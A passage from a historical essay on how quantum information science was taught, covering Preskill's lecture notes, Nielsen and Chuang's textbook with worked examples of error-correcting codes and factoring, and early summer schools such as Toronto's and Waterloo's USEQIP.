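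People have disagreed about the level of the course. ComPADRE, an online catalogue of physics teaching materials, describes it as an undergraduate course. In *quantum measurement, decoherence, etc*, a contributor to the Phys-L mailing list warned readers not to be misled by the course number, 219, because Caltech numbers its courses low and this one would be "five hundred something" anywhere else. Preskill regards it as graduate teaching, but he told Zierler that significant numbers of Caltech's ambitious undergraduates take such classes. A lecturer elsewhere who relied on ComPADRE's description might have given the notes to students who were not ready for them.

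### Releasing a book before it was finished

Preskill has long meant the notes to become a book. In the preface to *Quantum Shannon Theory*, Preskill (2016) describes it as the tenth and last chapter of a book that Cambridge University Press will eventually publish. He would not predict when, and wrote that the publisher had been "far too patient" with him. Ten years later he was still revising chapters one at a time on the course page.

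Preskill has still not finished all ten chapters, but he released them separately, so anyone with a Web connection could read the first six by 1998. That was two years before the publication of the textbook by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang, which he later recommended alongside them. He could also test revisions on a class. Students in the autumn of 2013 used new versions of Chapters 2 and 5, and the versions now on the course page date from July 2015. He asks readers to e-mail him about errors, but how many have done so is unknown.

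Preskill was also willing to publish uneven work. In the 2016 preface he admits that the level of detail varies and says he mostly chose topics that were useful and fairly easy to explain. He refers readers who want a more careful treatment to a textbook by Mark Wilde, but suggests that his own chapter may suit beginners better. An author finishing a book for print would have felt more pressure to make the coverage even, and might have taken longer to release anything beginners could use.

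The worst gap in the notes is Chapter 8, on fault tolerance, the theory of how to compute on encoded qubits when the gates that correct errors are themselves faulty. This theory is the full answer to Rolf Landauer's objection about noise, because a code is of little use if applying it causes more errors than it removes. Preskill has taught the subject repeatedly, but nobody has typeset the chapter. His students used his handwritten notes and a recent review article in 2009, and handwritten notes again in 2014. The scans on the course page date from 2011. Handwritten notes are harder to follow for readers who did not attend the lectures, but they are good enough for a lecturer and his class, which may be why typing the chapter never became urgent.

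Chapter 4 has been marked incomplete since 2001. Readers can choose between the original 28 pages and an unfinished version more than twice as long. Preskill assigned the unfinished version in 2008 and supplemented it with more handwritten notes. Chapter 7, on error correction, had no new typed version from 1999 until March 2026, even though error correction is one of his research subjects. Preskill's page still says that the chapter's figures are unavailable, but that remark may be older than the 2026 revision.

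Chapter 1 includes a survey of how one might build a quantum computer, but it has not changed since the fall of 1997 and is out of date on hardware. Preskill told Zierler that the first evidence of a superconducting circuit keeping a superposition for any useful time came only around 2000. By 2021 he ranked superconducting circuits and trapped ions as the two most advanced approaches. In 2013 he left the chapter as it was and added links beside it to two of his newer pieces.

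Revising the notes chapter by chapter also makes citations to them ambiguous. A reference to Preskill's Chapter 5 in a paper from 2000 is to the chapter on information theory, but Chapter 5 now covers circuits. The older files are still online, so a careful reader can work out which chapter was meant. In a citation to a printed book, the edition number would have made this clear.

### Who used the notes outside Caltech

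Preskill says that thousands of people have read the notes, and that he still often hears from people who got their introduction to quantum information from them. The figure of thousands is believable for free notes that have been online since the 1990s, but he gave no count of downloads, and downloads would not show how much of the notes people read. He is in a good position to know how often readers write to him, but those who write to thank him are the ones the notes helped, since readers who gave up early had no reason to get in touch.

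The praise on Phys-L has a similar weakness. The contributor called the notes "a well-made online book" of about 500 pages and said they were meant to be accessible to computer people who had seen hardly any quantum mechanics. This is one reader's useful opinion of what would suit beginners, but it isn't a beginner's report of what they learned from the notes. The ComPADRE entry is even weaker evidence, because its user rating for the course is 0.0 out of 5, presumably because nobody has rated it.

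Documents from the time are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. A September 2000 research paper, *Lossless quantum coding in many-letter spaces*, cites the unpublished notes by their Web address in the same list as Shannon's founding paper on communication. A 2012 survey, *Properties of the Quantum Channel*, still recommended the 1998 notes as a summary of quantum information theory, alongside textbooks by Nielsen and Chuang and by Wilde. Both citations are by researchers, however, who often cite works they did not learn from.

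Teachers who built their own courses on the notes had to work through at least part of them. Peng's (2003) *Quantum Computation Lecture Notes*, hosted on a computer science website at National Taiwan University, is a whole set based on Preskill's 1998 version. Peng kept the axioms and much of Preskill's wording but made some changes. Where Preskill defines a ket as a vector in a Hilbert space, Peng immediately adds that it can be written as a column of n numbers, which is how a programmer would store it. At the University of California, San Diego, McGreevy's (2015) *Physics 130C Lecture Notes, Winter 2015* lists Preskill's notes first among the sources his lectures borrow from.

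## Writing the textbook: Nielsen and Chuang

In 2000, three years after Preskill began posting his notes, Cambridge University Press published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. At almost 700 pages, it was longer than all of Preskill's notes are now and, unlike the notes, it was finished. People in the field call it "Mike and Ike", after an American brand of sweets.

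### Two authors and an editor

*Michael Nielsen* (Zierler, 2022) records Nielsen's account of how he came to the subject and the book. In 1992, aged 18 and a few weeks into his first quantum mechanics course at the University of Queensland, he asked the lecturer, Gerard Milburn, for something extra to read. Milburn gave him between 500 and 1,000 pages of photocopied papers, including ones by David Deutsch and Richard Feynman on quantum computing. Nielsen later did a doctorate with Carlton Caves at the University of New Mexico, finishing in 1998.

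Chuang has degrees in physics and electrical engineering from MIT and a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford, according to MIT Physics' *Isaac Chuang '90*. In 1997 he and his coworkers became the first to run a quantum algorithm in a laboratory.

Nielsen and Chuang met properly at a six-month workshop in Santa Barbara in the second half of 1996. Nielsen remembers that almost everyone in the field passed through, but he and Chuang stayed longest and often had lunch together. Nielsen had been thinking about a textbook for a year or two. That December Chuang submitted his thesis, and somebody showed it to Simon Capelin, a Cambridge University Press editor visiting Stanford, who asked Chuang whether he wanted to turn it into a book. A day or two later, in a Borders bookshop, Chuang asked Nielsen to write a book with him instead. Nielsen agreed without realizing how much work it would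 be.

The book took more than three years to write. Nielsen spent much of his time as a postdoctoral fellow at Caltech on it, and thinks he worked "far too hard". In the acknowledgements, he and Chuang thank 57 people by name for their help, including the mathematicians John Conway and Elliott Lieb, the computer scientists Dorit Aharonov and Richard Cleve, and David Wineland, who worked with trapped ions.

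Nielsen attributes much of the book's success to timing. The basic ideas of the field matured in the mid-to-late 1990s, while he and Chuang were writing, and he suspects that the same book two years earlier would have been the wrong one. This is plausible, since a book that went to press in early 1996 would have included Shor's nine-qubit code but missed most of the theory of fault tolerance.

### What they said it was for

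When the book came out, Nielsen explained its purpose in a University of Queensland press statement, *UQ researcher co-authors world-first quantum computation textbook* (2000). He wanted to help people learn the "basic language" of the field and find their way around it. He said computer scientists would struggle with introductions to quantum mechanics written by physicists, so he and Chuang had tried to put the material "into everyone's language", with all the key background in one place.

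The university called Nielsen and Chuang's book the world's first graduate textbook on the subject. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a graduate textbook, since Jozef Gruska had published a book on quantum computing in 1999 and several shorter introductions had appeared in 1998.

Nielsen and Chuang are more exact about their readers in *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*. They wrote for people with at least the background of a beginning graduate student in any one of computer science, mathematics or physics, who also had "a certain level of mathematical maturity" and wanted to learn the subject. They aimed to teach the background from all three disciplines and then develop the main results in detail, so that readers could go on to independent research.

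### Teaching both subjects first

Nielsen and Chuang teach both quantum mechanics and the basics of computer science, including Turing machines, so that physicists and computer scientists can use the same book. Ekert and Jozsa's review and Berthiaume's article, both from 1996, had each skipped the subject its intended readers already knew, and each had lost half of the possible readers. After an opening survey that requires no physics or computer science, the book has about 60 pages on quantum mechanics and about 50 on computer science, which together make up nearly a fifth of the main text.

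The quantum mechanics chapter teaches linear algebra from the definition of a basis, then sets out the postulates, general measurements, density operators and the Bell inequality. Atoms are not among these topics. Nielsen and Chuang thought that conventional courses, which depend heavily on partial differential equations, often hide the basic ideas, and they hoped that lecturers would also use their book to introduce physics students to quantum mechanics. The computer science chapter covers Turing machines, circuits, the classes P and NP (roughly, problems that a computer can solve efficiently and problems whose answers it can check efficiently) and the energy that computing requires.

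The drawback of this design is that every reader gets pages on things they already know. Nielsen and Chuang tell readers to concentrate on the background chapters they need and to come back later to fill any gaps. A diagram shows which chapters depend on which, so readers can plan their reading order. For teachers, the book outlines one-semester courses on either computation or information, and suggests that a full-year class could cover everything.

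Nielsen and Chuang go from the concrete to the abstract wherever they can, so they cover computation before information theory. Preskill originally taught these in the opposite order but later switched.

The book also sets out its notation in a list before the first chapter, which gives the names, matrices and symbols of the common gates. The Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so applying it twice restores the original state. This gives the book's readers a single convention for the minus sign, on which the two 1996 introductions differed.

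Another convention went against the habits of some physicists. The Z gate leaves |0⟩ unchanged and flips the sign of |1⟩. Physicists often give the plus sign to a system's excited state, which they would naturally label |1⟩, so they expected the reverse. Nielsen and Chuang chose the version that matches the usual numbering of matrix rows and columns, and remarked that the rest of the field already used it. In 2010 the experimentalist Rainer Blatt credited the book with introducing a common language. Nielsen and Chuang did not introduce this particular convention, but including it in such a widely owned book must have helped to spread it.

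### Exercises, histories and a chapter on hardware

The book has 598 exercises, according to the publisher's page for the 2011 hardback. Most appear within the text, next to the point they test, and should take a few minutes. Some replace a step in an argument because the authors think readers must work through that step themselves before they will believe it. The authors advise readers who get stuck on many of the exercises to go back and look for a concept they have missed.

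Longer problems at the ends of chapters introduce material that did not fit in the main text, and a few were unsolved when the book went to press. The book has no answer section, so a student working alone may not notice a mistake. Preskill's 2008–09 course page was more helpful in this respect because it included solutions.

Each chapter ends with a summary and a section called "History and further reading", which holds the chapter's citations. In the book's original *Endorsements*, Charles Bennett, one of the inventors of BB84, explains that this keeps footnotes from interrupting the exposition. A beginner can follow a proof without having to learn who improved which bound in which year, then turn to the section for that history and advice about what to read.

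Nielsen and Chuang had little further reading to recommend in 2000. Their preface lists nine overviews of particular subjects, four of which are doctoral theses, including Nielsen's own and Daniel Gottesman's on error correction. They also recommend Preskill's "superb lecture notes" for their different point of view.

Most of the book covers theory. Nielsen and Chuang wrote that they had no room for the many other areas of physics, chemistry and engineering that a fuller account of hardware would have required. Their one chapter on hardware still runs to about 76 pages, making it the second longest of the twelve. It covers the simple harmonic oscillator, single photons, atoms in optical cavities, trapped ions and nuclear magnetic resonance. For most of these, it describes the apparatus first, then the computation, and finally the drawbacks or the experiments. A theorist could learn from the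 chapter why building a quantum computer is hard, but an experimentalist would need other books.

Nielsen and Chuang apologize in the preface for giving too little space to hardware and two other subjects. They left out communication complexity, the study of how much people must communicate to compute something together, because they feared a chapter on it would be obsolete before the book came out. They covered the theory of how to measure entanglement only briefly because they thought it was not yet complete enough, even though entanglement was the focus of Nielsen's own research at the time.

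### A code with three qubits

The chapter on error correction shows how Nielsen and Chuang move from examples to theory. The three-qubit bit-flip code is on page 427, a matching code for another kind of error on page 430, Shor's nine-qubit code on page 432, and the general theory on page 435. The bit-flip code is also a good test of how well the book serves its two audiences, because physicists and computer scientists will find different parts of the code new.

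Start with an ordinary bit on a noisy line that flips each bit with probability p, independently of the others. The sender transmits 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, and the receiver takes the majority. This goes wrong only if two or three of the bits flip. There are three ways for exactly two to flip, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three flip with probability p³. The chance of failure is therefore

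3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.1 this is 0.028, so the error rate falls from one in 10 to about one in 36. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.0003, or roughly one in 3,400, so the code helps more when the line is less noisy. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, so the code has no effect on the error rate, and above that it makes errors more likely.

A computer scientist knows all this. The difficulty is in doing the same with a qubit, which nobody can copy and which a measurement disturbs. The sender takes a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and two more in |0⟩, and applies two controlled-NOT gates, each controlled by the first qubit and acting on one of the others. The result is

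α|000⟩ + β|111⟩.

This is an entangled state, not three copies. Measuring three copies of the 45-degree photon, where α and β are equal, would give all eight results from 000 to 111 equally often, while measuring the encoded state gives only 000 or 111.

If the second qubit flips, the state becomes α|010⟩ + β|101⟩. Measuring all three qubits to find the majority value would destroy the superposition, so the receiver instead checks whether pairs of qubits agree. To compare the first two, the receiver applies two controlled-NOTs to an extra qubit in |0⟩, one controlled by the first qubit and one by the second. In |010⟩ only the second gate flips the extra qubit, and in |101⟩ only the first does, so it ends as 1 in both terms and measuring it gives 1 with certainty. This result shows that the two qubits differ but gives no information about α and β, so the superposition survives. A second extra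 qubit compares the second and third in the same way, and the two results together identify which qubit flipped.

| Qubit that flipped | First and second | Second and third | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | none |
| First | differ | agree | flip the first |
| Second | differ | differ | flip the second |
| Third | agree | differ | flip the third |

If two qubits flip, the comparisons identify the wrong qubit. For example, if the first and second flip, the state becomes α|110⟩ + β|001⟩. The receiver finds that only the third disagrees, flips it, and ends with α|111⟩ + β|000⟩, in which α and β are swapped. The receiver cannot tell that this has happened. The probability of failure is again 3p² − 2p³.

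The comparison is the new part for a physicist who has never studied codes. It is the parity check, which Ekert and Jozsa's review did not include.

Physicists also had a deeper doubt. Nielsen told Zierler that most of them, himself included, were shocked that anyone could protect a quantum state from noise, because such states seem so delicate and so analog. A qubit can drift slightly as well as flip. Suppose the first qubit drifts, so that the encoded state becomes

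√(1 − ε²) (α|000⟩ + β|111⟩) + iε (α|100⟩ + β|011⟩),

where ε is small and i is the square root of −1. The two comparisons now force a choice. With probability 1 − ε² both come out as "agree", and the state that remains is the original one, with the drift gone. With probability ε² the first comparison comes out as "differ", and the state that remains has a complete flip, which the receiver can undo. (The leftover factor i multiplies the whole state and has no effect on any measurement.) For ε = 0.1, the full flip happens once in a hundred times. The measurement turns a continuous range of errors into a short list, and a code only has to deal with the list.

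The computer scientist is surprised by the phase flip, an error that ordinary bits can't have. It changes the sign of |1⟩ and leaves |0⟩ alone, so it turns the encoded state into α|000⟩ − β|111⟩. The three labels still agree in both terms, so neither comparison detects the error. The code also makes phase errors more likely, because a phase flip on any one of the three qubits now spoils the state. If each qubit has a phase flip with probability 0.01, the encoded qubit has an error with probability about 0.03.

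The remedy is to use |+⟩ and |−⟩ in place of |0⟩ and |1⟩. A phase flip exchanges these two states, so encoding a qubit as α|+++⟩ + β|−−−⟩ protects it from a single phase flip just as the bit-flip code protects it from a single bit flip. By this point both readers have seen every idea in Shor's code, which combines the two codes by encoding each of the three qubits in the bit-flip code, for a total of nine qubits.

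### The first reviews

David DiVincenzo (2001) reviewed the book for the journal *Quantum Information and Computation*. In *Book Review on Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, he compares Nielsen and Chuang's work to drawing the blueprint of a large building that nobody had mapped before. He particularly admired the places where they went beyond the published papers. One is the Solovay–Kitaev theorem, which says that a small fixed set of gates can quickly approximate any other gate. Solovay and Kitaev had not fully published their results, and DiVincenzo judged the book's account the most complete and the clearest. Another is the security of BB84, which Shor had once tried and failed to prove. Shor and Preskill had recently found a simpler proof, and Nielsen and Chuang, after long discussions with them, were the first to spell it out in full.

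He expected that even the most advanced graduate course would get through only part of the book, and he thought it was probably too hard for undergraduates, who would need a completely different approach, probably from other authors. He also noted that the book had almost nothing on the theory of entanglement and nothing on communication complexity or the new methods of computing by teleportation, not even those that one of the two authors had invented. He sympathized with the omissions, since including everything would have taken three volumes.

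Daniel James, who worked at Los Alamos, predicted in his Physics Today review, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (James 2001), that the book would probably become a standard text. He thought the authors were right to treat the key issues in depth and to concentrate on what a quantum computer can do rather than how to build one. His list of omissions differs from DiVincenzo's and includes decoherence-free subspaces, sets of states that certain kinds of noise leave untouched, and schemes that store information in continuous quantities instead of qubits. But he declined to criticize the authors for these gaps, because nobody can tell which topics will last in a young field and the book gives readers the background to learn the rest. He referred readers to two collections by other editors for experiments.

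James gives the price of Nielsen and Chuang's book as $47.95 in paperback and $130 in hardback. Reviewers had complained that Peres's book cost too much for graduate students, a problem that at least the paperback of Nielsen and Chuang avoided.

Both reviews are informed and specific, and their reservations make the praise easier to believe. But DiVincenzo is one of the 57 people the authors thank, and both reviewers already knew the subject, so they could judge whether the explanations were right and clear to an expert. Neither reports having taught from the book. Bennett's endorsement comes closest to a claim about learners. He thought an independent student could spend "an enjoyable year" with the book and come out ready for research, but this was a prediction about a new book.

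### "Too elementary"

Lov Grover, who discovered the quantum search algorithm covered in one of its chapters, reviewed the book for the *American Journal of Physics* in 2002. He recalled a postdoctoral researcher who dismissed it as "too elementary" because it did not even expect readers to know quantum mechanics.

Nielsen and Chuang don't appear to have responded directly to the postdoc's criticism, but what they had already published effectively answers it. They had not expected readers to know quantum mechanics because many of their intended readers did not. The postdoc had described the design correctly but mistaken it for a fault. Readers who already knew quantum mechanics could begin with the chapter on circuits.

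The complaint also seems to conflict with DiVincenzo's view that the book is too advanced for undergraduates. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing Introduction to Quantum Information Science*, a later Physics Today review of two other textbooks, calls the book probably too unwieldy for most undergraduates. The complaint and these views are about different things. The book requires little knowledge at the start but a good deal of mathematical skill, and it gets harder quickly. A second-year student might know all the prerequisites and still not manage the pace. A postdoc might find the opening chapters slow and the last two very hard.

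The complaint points to a real risk. A physicist who sees a chapter called "Introduction to quantum mechanics" will be tempted to skip it, and DiVincenzo warned that the chapter only looks elementary. It carefully explains how to combine the state spaces of several systems, a topic that ordinary textbooks barely mention and their readers then forget or misunderstand. It also covers general measurements and density operators, which most physics degrees left out. Nielsen and Chuang's advice to concentrate on the chapters one needs works only for readers who know which topics they are missing. A short test at the front, with a few questions on the partial trace for physicists and a few on NP for computer scientists, might have helped more of them find the right pages.

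The book may not have suited readers from every field equally well. Bennett described it as covering the field "from a physics perspective" and recommended Gruska's book as its computer science counterpart. Computer scientists could follow it, but it presented the subject as a physicist would. Later authors wrote specifically for computer scientists.

### The tenth anniversary edition

In 2010 the publisher brought out a second edition with a new introduction and afterword, but left the twelve chapters essentially unchanged. The preface still calls the Fourier transform and search the two fundamental quantum algorithms "presently known". Page 554 still presents as open the conjecture that entangling the inputs to a noisy quantum channel never increases the amount of ordinary information the channel can carry, although the afterword reports its disproof.

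Nielsen and Chuang first described the book as an overview that took readers close to the frontier of research. Ten years later, they called it a foundation for people who wanted a broad view of the field or a way into the newer papers. They could do so without rewriting the book because, in their judgment, the theoretical foundations had hardly changed, and even in algorithms the main insights were the same as in 2000.

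The afterword covers the progress Nielsen and Chuang thought most striking. One example is the cluster-state computer, which starts from a fixed entangled state and computes only by measuring its qubits one at a time, so the choice of measurements is the program. Another is the discovery that two quantum channels, each useless on its own for sending qubits, can carry them when used together. The afterword describes these results in a few pages, without exercises, so a reader learns that they exist but not how to use them.

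Leaving the chapters alone let the gaps in the book grow, but it had one advantage over Preskill's practice of revising piece by piece, because a citation to a section means much the same in either edition.

### Reading it in 2026

The chapters on mathematics have aged least. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, wrote for the 2010 edition that the section on trace distance and fidelity alone had been worth many times the price to him. Both measure how alike two quantum states are. If someone uses a coin toss to prepare a system in one of two states, the best possible measurement identifies the state with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the trace distance between the two.

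The trace distance D between a photon in |+⟩ and half of an entangled pair is 1/2, so the best success rate for telling them apart is 3/4. A 45-degree measurement achieves this rate. If the result is −, the photon must have come from a pair, and if it is +, one guesses |+⟩. This method is always right for a photon in |+⟩ and right half the time for a photon from a pair, which makes 3/4 overall. The calculation doesn't depend on how advanced the hardware is, so a student can learn it as well from the 2000 edition as from anything newer.

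The book needs more supplementing on error correction. Its treatment of stabilizer codes is still a sound basis, but its contents include nothing on the surface code, which arranges qubits on a flat grid and checks only small groups of neighbours. Laboratories find this much easier to build than a code whose checks connect distant qubits. In 2012 Austin Fowler, Matteo Mariantoni, John Martinis and Andrew Cleland published a long tutorial on the surface code. According to the podcast The New Quantum Era, Martinis co-wrote it to turn the theory into something experimentalists could build. Preskill's free chapter on the general theory of error correction, which he revised in March 2026, supplements the book's older material.

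The chapters on information theory do not cover the channel results in the afterword, and they have only about eleven pages on entanglement as a resource. Mark Wilde's textbook and Preskill's Chapter 10, last revised in June 2025, are now better places to learn these subjects. For algorithms, Preskill's Chapter 6 is twenty years newer than the book.

The hardware chapter is the most dated part of the book. Superconducting circuits, one of the two approaches that Preskill ranked highest in 2021, have no section of their own, while nuclear magnetic resonance, the technique behind the first experiments, gets about nineteen pages. Even the afterword is out of date, since it describes three-qubit superconducting systems as "nearly within reach". The section on trapped ions is still useful for the basic physics. For the current state of the machines, readers could start with Preskill's keynote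 address of December 2025, which Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) prints in full.

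## Running schools that bring in people from other disciplines

A reader stuck on an exercise in Nielsen and Chuang's book had no answers to check and often no colleague to ask. Schools helped by bringing newcomers together with researchers for a week or two. The earliest schools were held before the book was published. Several other early gatherings were research meetings, which would have been much less useful to a beginner.

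### The early schools and meetings

| Place | Date | Kind of event | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, Bristol | November 1996 to April 1997 | lecture series | no |
| Benasque, Spain | 1998, 2000, 2003, 2005, 2009 | research meeting | yes |
| Newton Institute, Cambridge | May to August 1999 | research programme | no |
| Turin | July 1999 | school | no |
| Fields Institute, Toronto | May 2001 | school | yes, every year |
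| Varenna, Italy | 2001 and 2005 | schools | two separate courses |
| Trieste | October 2002 | workshop with introductory lectures | no |
| Benasque | June 2006 | school | no |
| University of Waterloo | since 2009 | school for undergraduates | yes, nearly every year |

Some of the single events may have had successors under other names.

The Bristol lectures began almost a year before Preskill's course. Lo, Popescu and Spiller (1998) turned them into a book, *Introduction to Quantum Computation and Information*, with eleven chapters by twelve authors, some of whom had not lectured. The book assumes basic quantum mechanics and explains anything more advanced, so it suited physicists better than computer scientists. Preskill's own notes still lack their chapter on fault tolerance, but he wrote the one in this book, so his readers have had a typeset account of the subject since 1998.

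The Turin school ran from 12 to 23 July 1999 and also produced a book. *Quantum computation and quantum information theory* (Macchiavello, Palma and Zeilinger, 2000) is a 517-page collection of reprinted research papers with introductory notes. According to the publisher's description, specialists chose the papers partly for their value in teaching. The fourteen sections start with introductory concepts and end with six kinds of hardware. The book gave students a selection of papers and an order to read them in, which quant-ph did not, although each paper kept its own notation. One piece, an introduction to quantum complexity, was entirely new. Presumably no existing paper explained the subject well enough to physicists, the readers the publisher expected.

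The Newton Institute's programme was for people already doing research. In their organizers' report, *Complexity, Computation and the Physics of Information*, Knight, Solovay and colleagues count about 100 researchers at its main workshop, from chemistry, several branches of physics, mathematics and computer science. Both doctoral students and senior researchers spoke, and many talks covered results that had not yet appeared even as preprints. The workshop mixed disciplines as well as any school did, but the students who presented new results had already entered the field. A newcomer who did not know what a density operator was would have had trouble following talks on the latest theorems about entanglement.

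The meetings at Benasque, a village in the Pyrenees, were not schools either, although they took place in a former primary school. According to Benasque Center for Science's *History*, the centre gave each participant a desk and a computer account and scheduled at most two talks a day. Ignacio Cirac and Artur Ekert organized the quantum information sessions and were still doing so in 2009, according to Benasque Center for Science's *Quantum Information*. In June 2006 the centre held a school, which Benasque Center for Science's *Summer School on Scalable Quantum Information Processing and Computing* describes as part of the training programme of SCALA, a project with European Union funding. Most of the ten lecturers on the preliminary list were to speak about hardware, and SCALA's students had some priority if too many people applied.

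The Italian Physical Society runs schools at Varenna, on Lake Como, each on a different part of physics. The 2001 school, on experiments in quantum information, had 12 lecturers, 13 seminar speakers and 49 students from eleven countries. Another, in 2005, filled all of its nearly 100 places. The organizers in 2001 admitted that so much experimental physics, from single photons to superconductors, was a challenge for students. Those students were mostly moving from one part of physics to another, and a computer scientist would have had much more to learn.

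The workshop held at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste from 14 to 25 October 2002 was somewhere between a school and a research meeting. ICTP's *Final List of Participants* counts 93 visitors. ICTP's *Workshop on Quantum Information and Quantum Computation* gives the timetable, in which lecturers usually had two hours for a subject and participants from Tunis, Kolkata, Hefei and elsewhere gave talks of 10 or 15 minutes. Lecturers often put their notes online. The topics followed a physicist's order, starting with a day mostly on entanglement and reaching algorithms only on the third day.

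In 2002, the University of Alberta held a quantum computing summer school for researchers in artificial intelligence, computer science, physics, mathematics and engineering. *Proceedings of Quantum Computing Summer School* (Fortin, Antoniu and colleagues, 2002) contains the slides. The organizers wanted to teach the basics to people in and around the university, and then start joint research projects with them.

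### Five days in Toronto

The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre, held its school from 14 to 18 May 2001. The institute's *Summer School in Quantum Information Processing* describes the intended audience as scientists in general, including computer scientists who knew little quantum mechanics and physicists who knew little complexity theory. The sixteen lecturers also came from several disciplines, and included Umesh Vazirani, a theoretical computer scientist, and Aephraim Steinberg, who does experiments on entangled photons.

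The organizers promised that roughly 80% of the lectures would be tutorials and that the advanced material would come mainly on the Friday. The Fields Institute timetable lists 22 lectures, 18 of them (82%) before Friday. But those 18 include John Watrous's lecture on quantum interactive proofs and Ronald de Wolf's on lower bounds, both surveys of recent research, so 80% was probably an overestimate.

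Unlike papers in a collection of reprints, the early lectures built on one another. Michael Nielsen spoke for the first three hours and required only basic linear algebra. Peter Høyer then introduced algorithms, assuming no knowledge of quantum computing beyond what Nielsen had taught that day. The next morning, Michele Mosca and Alain Tapp extended Høyer's examples. Gilles Brassard, who had two hours on quantum cryptography, assumed no knowledge of ordinary cryptography.

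Mosca's lecture shows that someone who knew linear algebra could get as far as factoring by the second day. According to the Fields Institute abstracts, he based much of it on Kitaev's approach, which turns factoring into a search for an eigenvalue, the number by which an operation multiplies a state that it otherwise leaves unchanged.

Take 15 again, with the number 7. Let U be the operation that multiplies by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 15. It takes |1⟩ to |7⟩, |7⟩ to |4⟩, |4⟩ to |13⟩ and |13⟩ back to |1⟩. Doing this four times changes nothing, so each eigenvalue of U on these states gives 1 when raised to the fourth power. The eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i, or

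e^(2πik/4), for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Now let a control qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 decide whether U acts on a register that is in one of the matching states. The register does not change, and the control qubit becomes

(|0⟩ + e^(2πik/4)|1⟩)/√2.

The eigenvalue has moved to the control qubit, which is what Mosca meant by "kicked back". With more control qubits, for U applied twice, four times and so on, a Fourier transform run in reverse gives the fraction k/4. The special states of the register don't need to be prepared, because |1⟩ is an equal superposition of all four. The only drawback is that k is random. Half the runs succeed, because k is 1 or 3 and the denominator of the fraction is 4, which is the period. If k is 2, the fraction is 1/2, which would mean a period of 2, but 7² leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1, so one knows to try again. If k is 0, the run gives no information.

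A physicist would have known about eigenvalues, and a computer scientist would have seen more quickly why finding the period efficiently matters. Mosca pointed out that his method and Shor's lead to the same circuit. Shor himself explained factoring on the Thursday.

The school could also cover topics the new textbook did not, since a lecture does little harm if it is out of date in a year. Richard Cleve lectured on communication complexity, and Vazirani talked about computing by slow, "adiabatic" changes to a quantum system, which other researchers had only recently proposed.

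The timetable included no problem classes. Participants could ask questions over coffee, but nothing required them to test their understanding, and it is easy to follow a good lecturer for an hour and then be unable to do the calculation.

People who weren't in Toronto could use some of the school's material, because the Fields Institute put audio or slides online for 19 of the 22 lectures. The other three were by Høyer, Watrous and Vazirani. Høyer's lecture is the most serious omission, since Mosca and Tapp built on it. The slides weren't always easy to use. Emanuel Knill asked people not to print his slides on error correction, because they would get more than 40 pages, most nearly identical.

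### A school that moved from city to city

The Toronto school became a series. *10th Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information*, an announcement by the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences, dates the series from 2001 and lists Toronto among the earlier hosts. Later schools were in Montreal, Calgary, Waterloo, Sherbrooke and Vancouver, which spread the work of organizing them. The series returned to Toronto in August 2015, according to the Fields Institute's *CSSQI 2015*.

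The intended audience became younger. By 2004, University of Waterloo's *4th annual Canadian Summer School for Quantum Information* described the school as being for selected graduate students near the start of their studies. But they didn't need to know the subject. PIMS's *13th Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information*, from 2013, still describes the school as being for computer scientists, physicists and mathematicians with little or no background in it. CryptoWorks21's *Calgary hosts quantum summer school* reports that more than 60 graduate students from 17 institutions on four continents came that year.

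PIMS's *Sixth Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information Processing*, from 2006, lists the same four groups of topics as the 2013 announcement: information theory, algorithms and lower bounds, implementations and models, and communication. The field may have settled on its topics by 2006, or somebody may have reused the text. The lectures under those headings had certainly changed. In 2013 Austin Fowler gave three lectures on the surface code, a subject missing from Nielsen and Chuang's book. A school that meets every year can cover new research much sooner than a textbook can.

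Recordings also got better. IQST's *Videos and slides from the 2003 Quantum Summer School* has video of the lectures in Calgary, starting with a two-part introduction by Cleve.

### Two weeks for undergraduates

Mosca and Raymond Laflamme, who had helped organize the Toronto school, later wrote an introductory textbook with Phillip Kaye. Students now receive the book before they arrive at the Undergraduate School on Experimental Quantum Information Processing (USEQIP), which the University of Waterloo has run since 2009. Donohue, Laforest and colleagues describe the school in *USEQIP* (2026) in enough detail for others to copy much of it.

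USEQIP lasts two weeks. Most students are in their third year or later and have taken courses in linear algebra and quantum mechanics. They get practice problems along with the book, and in recent years they have also had a Discord server where they can work on the problems together before they meet. This makes students more likely to have tried a calculation before they arrive, and it gives them somebody to ask.

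The first morning is a three-hour review of kets, ordinary measurements, gates as matrices, entanglement and density operators. Many of the students have seen this material before, but Donohue and colleagues keep the review because students from different disciplines need "a common language and notation". In the afternoon, a second lecture applies these tools to circuits, teleportation and the proof that nobody can copy an unknown state.

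After that the lectures turn to the spin of an atomic nucleus, which has two levels and so can serve as a qubit. Starting with spin, rather than a particle's position as many courses do, lets students use two-by-two matrices from the beginning and see a gate as a rotation of something real. The same mathematics also applies to photons, superconducting circuits and trapped ions.

### What the students do in the laboratory

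In the first experiments, students use nuclear magnetic resonance to control the spins in a liquid with radio pulses. They use a sample of water as one qubit and a sample of chloroform containing carbon-13 as two. They find the frequency at which the qubit responds, work out how long a pulse must last to produce a particular gate, and watch noise destroy the superposition.

In the early years of Waterloo's school, students used large research spectrometers and spent so much time adjusting the magnetic field that they often had little left for controlling qubits. The school switched to desktop machines because they are cheaper and simpler, and several can run at once. The instructions use the language of quantum information rather than magnetic resonance, so students who will never use a spectrometer again learn something they can apply to other hardware.

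Another experiment tests a Bell inequality. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each receive one photon of an entangled pair. Alice chooses between two filter settings, a and a′, and Bob between b and b′. Each result counts as +1 or −1. If every photon carried a prepared answer for both settings, then for each pair the quantity

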